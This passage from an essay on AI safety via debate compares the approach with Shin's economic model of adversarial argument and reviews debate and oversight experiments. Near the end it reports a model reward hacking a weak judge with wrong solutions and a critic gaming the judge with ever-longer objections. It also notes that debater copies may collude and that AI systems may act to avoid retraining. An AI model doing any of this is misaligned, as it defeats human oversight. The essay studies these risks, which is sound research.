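Trusting any answer that both experts recommend is risky against a more careful opponent. Once listeners follow this rule, the expert who profits from their mistakes should always contradict the honest one. The rule was useful only because the hostile experts sometimes told the truth against their own interests.

Fining experts for lying made them much more reliable. A $15 fine raised the chance of a correct answer by 56 percentage points compared with the control group. A $1 fine raised it by 51, even though a hostile expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 listeners. Shin assumes that nobody can forge evidence. The experts in this experiment could make any claim they liked, but a small fine was enough to discourage many false ones.

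In another version, the experts could exchange reasons for their answers over three rounds, choosing from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or writing their own. This did not make the experts more honest. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so participants always saw two contradictory recommendations. Even so, their chance of answering correctly was 44 percentage points higher than the control group's. When experts had to pay $1 for each reason they gave, the gain was 43 points.

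In a further version, the experimenter checked every statement and replaced any false one with the truth. Participants' chance of answering correctly then rose by 54 percentage points, and it did not rise further because some of them did not follow the advice. Hearing an honest expert argue with a liar gave participants about four-fifths of this benefit.

Participants probably improved because they checked the experts' reasons for themselves, the one exception Boudreau and McCubbins had allowed for in their prediction. The experts were free to say nothing, but participants always heard from both, so they never had to interpret silence as the arbitrator does in Shin's model. The problems were also school mathematics, where a good hint can make the answer obvious within a minute. The result therefore supports adversarial argument when the judge can follow the reasons, but is less useful for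 predicting what happens when the judge can't.

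## What the model does and does not say about AI debate

The judge in an AI debate may be unable to answer the question even with time and effort, so anything the judge learns has to come from the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one system gains exactly what the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty should be the winning strategy, and training should lead both systems towards it.

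The justification comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. The judge cannot count them. But if Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob can say which. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Bob cannot name a faulty half, the judge can accept Alice's total without checking it, which is a form of inference from silence.

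Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a second debater, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

### Links between the two literatures

Shin's article does not appear to have influenced this work. Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy and suggest that knowing when it reaches the truth would help in designing debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compares AI debate with adversarial and inquisitorial law, but it relies on legal scholars rather than economists. These scholars complain that in adversarial trials the more skilful advocate may win, and that each side can surprise the other with evidence kept secret until the trial.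 A neutral magistrate avoids these problems, but an AI magistrate would first have to be trained to seek the truth.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to Shin's subject. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, cites Milgrom's 1981 work on verifiable disclosure. AISI asks how AI systems with their own aims would choose what to reveal in a debate, and under what assumptions debate fails. It also notes that AI systems differ from the agents in most economic models because training can change their aims in response to their earlier behaviour. A system that can predict such changes may act to avoid them, whereas Shin's parties only want to win the case at hand.

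### Comparing the assumptions

Shin's result is therefore a precedent for AI debate only by analogy, and several of his assumptions do not carry over.

| | Shin's model | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Parties can hide it but not forge it | Debaters can make false claims, or arguments too complex to check |
| Debaters' knowledge | One party may be better informed than the other | Both debaters are often copies of one model |
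| Judge's knowledge | As good as the parties', on average | Usually much worse than the debaters' |
| Interests | Each party wants a fixed ruling | In the original proposal, debaters choose their answers and may agree |
| Judge's reasoning | Perfect | Limited |
| Collusion | None | Possible, especially between copies |

Debate needs some evidence that nobody can forge. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. In experiments with written texts, software therefore confirms that the debaters' quotations are genuine. For other claims, the judge depends on the opponent to expose falsehoods. In the two-state example, the hearing was worthless when the parties could forge evidence freely, but an opponent who exposed every forgery would make forging pointless and so restore Shin's assumption that evidence cannot be forged.

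This repair fails when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but cannot show where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 in debates between people, mainly about physics. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which neither side could confidently identify the faulty step. Theorists have since looked for rules that provably lead to correct outcomes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents one set of rules with worst-case guarantees based on dominant strategies (those that are best whatever the opponent does).

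When both debaters are copies of one model, they don't differ in skill. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* counts this as an advantage over the courtroom, but it is a drawback for Shin's argument, because the adversarial procedure in the two-state example had no advantage when the parties were equally informed.

When the debaters are identical, the judge can still learn from a debater's silence if true answers are harder to attack than false ones. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that a critic produces a convincing objection to 80% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. When the critic fails to produce one, the odds that the answer is right rise from even to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If the critic could object equally well to both kinds, the judge would learn nothing from its failure. AI debate therefore relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a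 lie, where Shin's model relies on unequal information.

Debate also compares more favourably when a judge working alone knows much less than the debaters, as a human overseeing a very capable AI system would. Suppose that each debater in the two-state example has a 60% chance of finding proof and a judge working alone has a 20% chance. The judge alone errs in 40% of cases and the debate in 20%, even though the odds stay even when both debaters are silent. A neutral AI assistant with the debaters' knowledge would provide the same gain, because the gain comes from that knowledge. Shin's result would favour debate even over such an assistant, but only under conditions that identical debaters do not meet.

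The parties in Shin's model always disagree. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so that neither has to defend a falsehood, but the judge then hears no opposing case. This is risky because Boudreau and McCubbins found that people readily believed two experts who agreed. The zero-sum reward partly reduces this risk, since a debater who knows the shared answer is wrong can win by saying so. It does not help when both debaters, as copies of the same AI, make the same mistake.

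The zero-sum reward also discourages collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the debaters could then agree on a consistent set of lies. But opposed rewards do not guarantee that debaters will oppose each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists its assumption that they will as a limitation of its debate experiments. AISI notes that AI systems may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises to cooperate more credible than those between people.

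### Rules that do not rely on the judge's inference

Block and Parker's judges did not draw the inferences that Shin's arbitrator draws, and there is little reason to expect judges of AI debates to draw them unaided. One remedy is to work out the rule for choosing a winner in advance. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how a judge should design this rule when arguments are verifiable and each debater only wants to win.

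In their main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one answer and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know which answer has the 32. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each may submit four supporting cases, which the politician checks. Both economists can find four, so the submissions alone do not show which side has more. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference beforehand, such as for cases from countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases to choose from is more likely to be able to satisfy it.

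The advantage can be very large, because 35,960 sets of four can be drawn from 32 cases but only 70 from 8 cases. Suppose the politician puts all the sets available to either economist in a random order, announces the order, and chooses whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The wrong economist then wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If the economists also know each other's cases, Heckett and Conitzer show that a different rule chooses correctly at least 99.99% of the time.

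As in Shin's model, what a party fails to produce counts against it. But the judge only has to apply the rule, and the two debaters can be equally well informed. The method depends on the right side having many more good arguments and on the judge being able to verify each one. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a given debate has an error-free rule is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

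### Early experiments

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant is an interested party and argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so this comparison provides little evidence about Shin's inquisitor. A judge working alone or with a neutral assistant is closer to that inquisitor.

Irving and colleagues' experiment resembles Shin's comparison in some ways. Two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and a judge program saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, so their two biased selections together led to better results than the same number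 of random pixels.

Some of this gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The players also had far more information than the judge because they saw the whole image. The judge had learnt from randomly chosen pixels and did not account for the players' motives, so the result shows the value of well-chosen evidence rather than of drawing inferences from what the players leave out.

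*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had human judges answer questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With GPT-4 in both roles, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. The study did not test judges working alone, but they began nearly all the debates close to 50–50, so without help they would mostly have been guessing.

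This study also contains slight evidence of inference from silence. Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two human debaters did together, yet the judges of debates were more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it but did not. But they suggest that where this inference is unsafe, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its case. This rule would protect against weak opponents but give up some of the power of Irving and colleagues' design.

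Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added the missing baseline. They used language models as judges on nine tasks and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate also beat the judge alone, as Khan and colleagues had found on a single reading task the same year. But debate did not match a judge who read the article. Similarly, in the two-state example, an inquisitor who knew everything the parties knew made fewer errors than the adversarial arbitrator. On tasks such as mathematics, where judge and debaters had the same material, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

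### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closest to testing a neutral assistant. They asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which had no assigned side and was right about 75% of the time. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help on questions where GPT-4's own answer was wrong.

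*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judges' accuracy before and after a debate. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that dealt with a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

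In each group, about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about the topic and half with a correct one, but the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Part of its gain may therefore be a return towards that level. Its final accuracy was about nine points above the consultancy group's, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, that gap could easily be luck. Combining several judges' verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

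Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer wrong answers for debate to correct than right answers for it to overturn.

Opposition itself did not help the judges in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 study by Jiang, Chen and colleagues. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weaker AI judges answered 19.6% correctly on their own and 49.2% after a debate, but tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have given 50%. The debate narrowed the choice to two answers but did not help the judges pick the right one.

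The same judges were 57.0% accurate when the two models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments. In one respect this is closer to Shin's model than debate is, because his parties present evidence but do not answer each other. Accuracy was highest, at 62.1%, when the models could change their minds and tried to resolve the disagreement together. They nearly always agreed on an answer, and the judges nearly always accepted it. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be truthful, an assumption that debate is meant to avoid.

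Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify conditions under which adding a second AI is useful. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of models tested, and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

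The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations without a gain, the judge treated the objections as testimony and checked less than it had without a critic. Adding rebuttals to the initial critique had no measurable benefit. The critic could agree with the proposer, so Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. Their result is therefore better evidence for independent checking than for a contest between interested parties.

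These experiments test debate on finished models, but Irving and colleagues proposed it for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge providing the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learnt to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, whose reward rose as the model's fell, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

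The judge without a critic also differs from Shin's inquisitor, because its only evidence came from a model learning to persuade it. In this study, the critic helped mainly by limiting that persuasion. But critics can also exploit a judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Fluet and Lanzi's cross-examiner discredits honest plaintiffs because it too gains from every successful attack. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain real errors.
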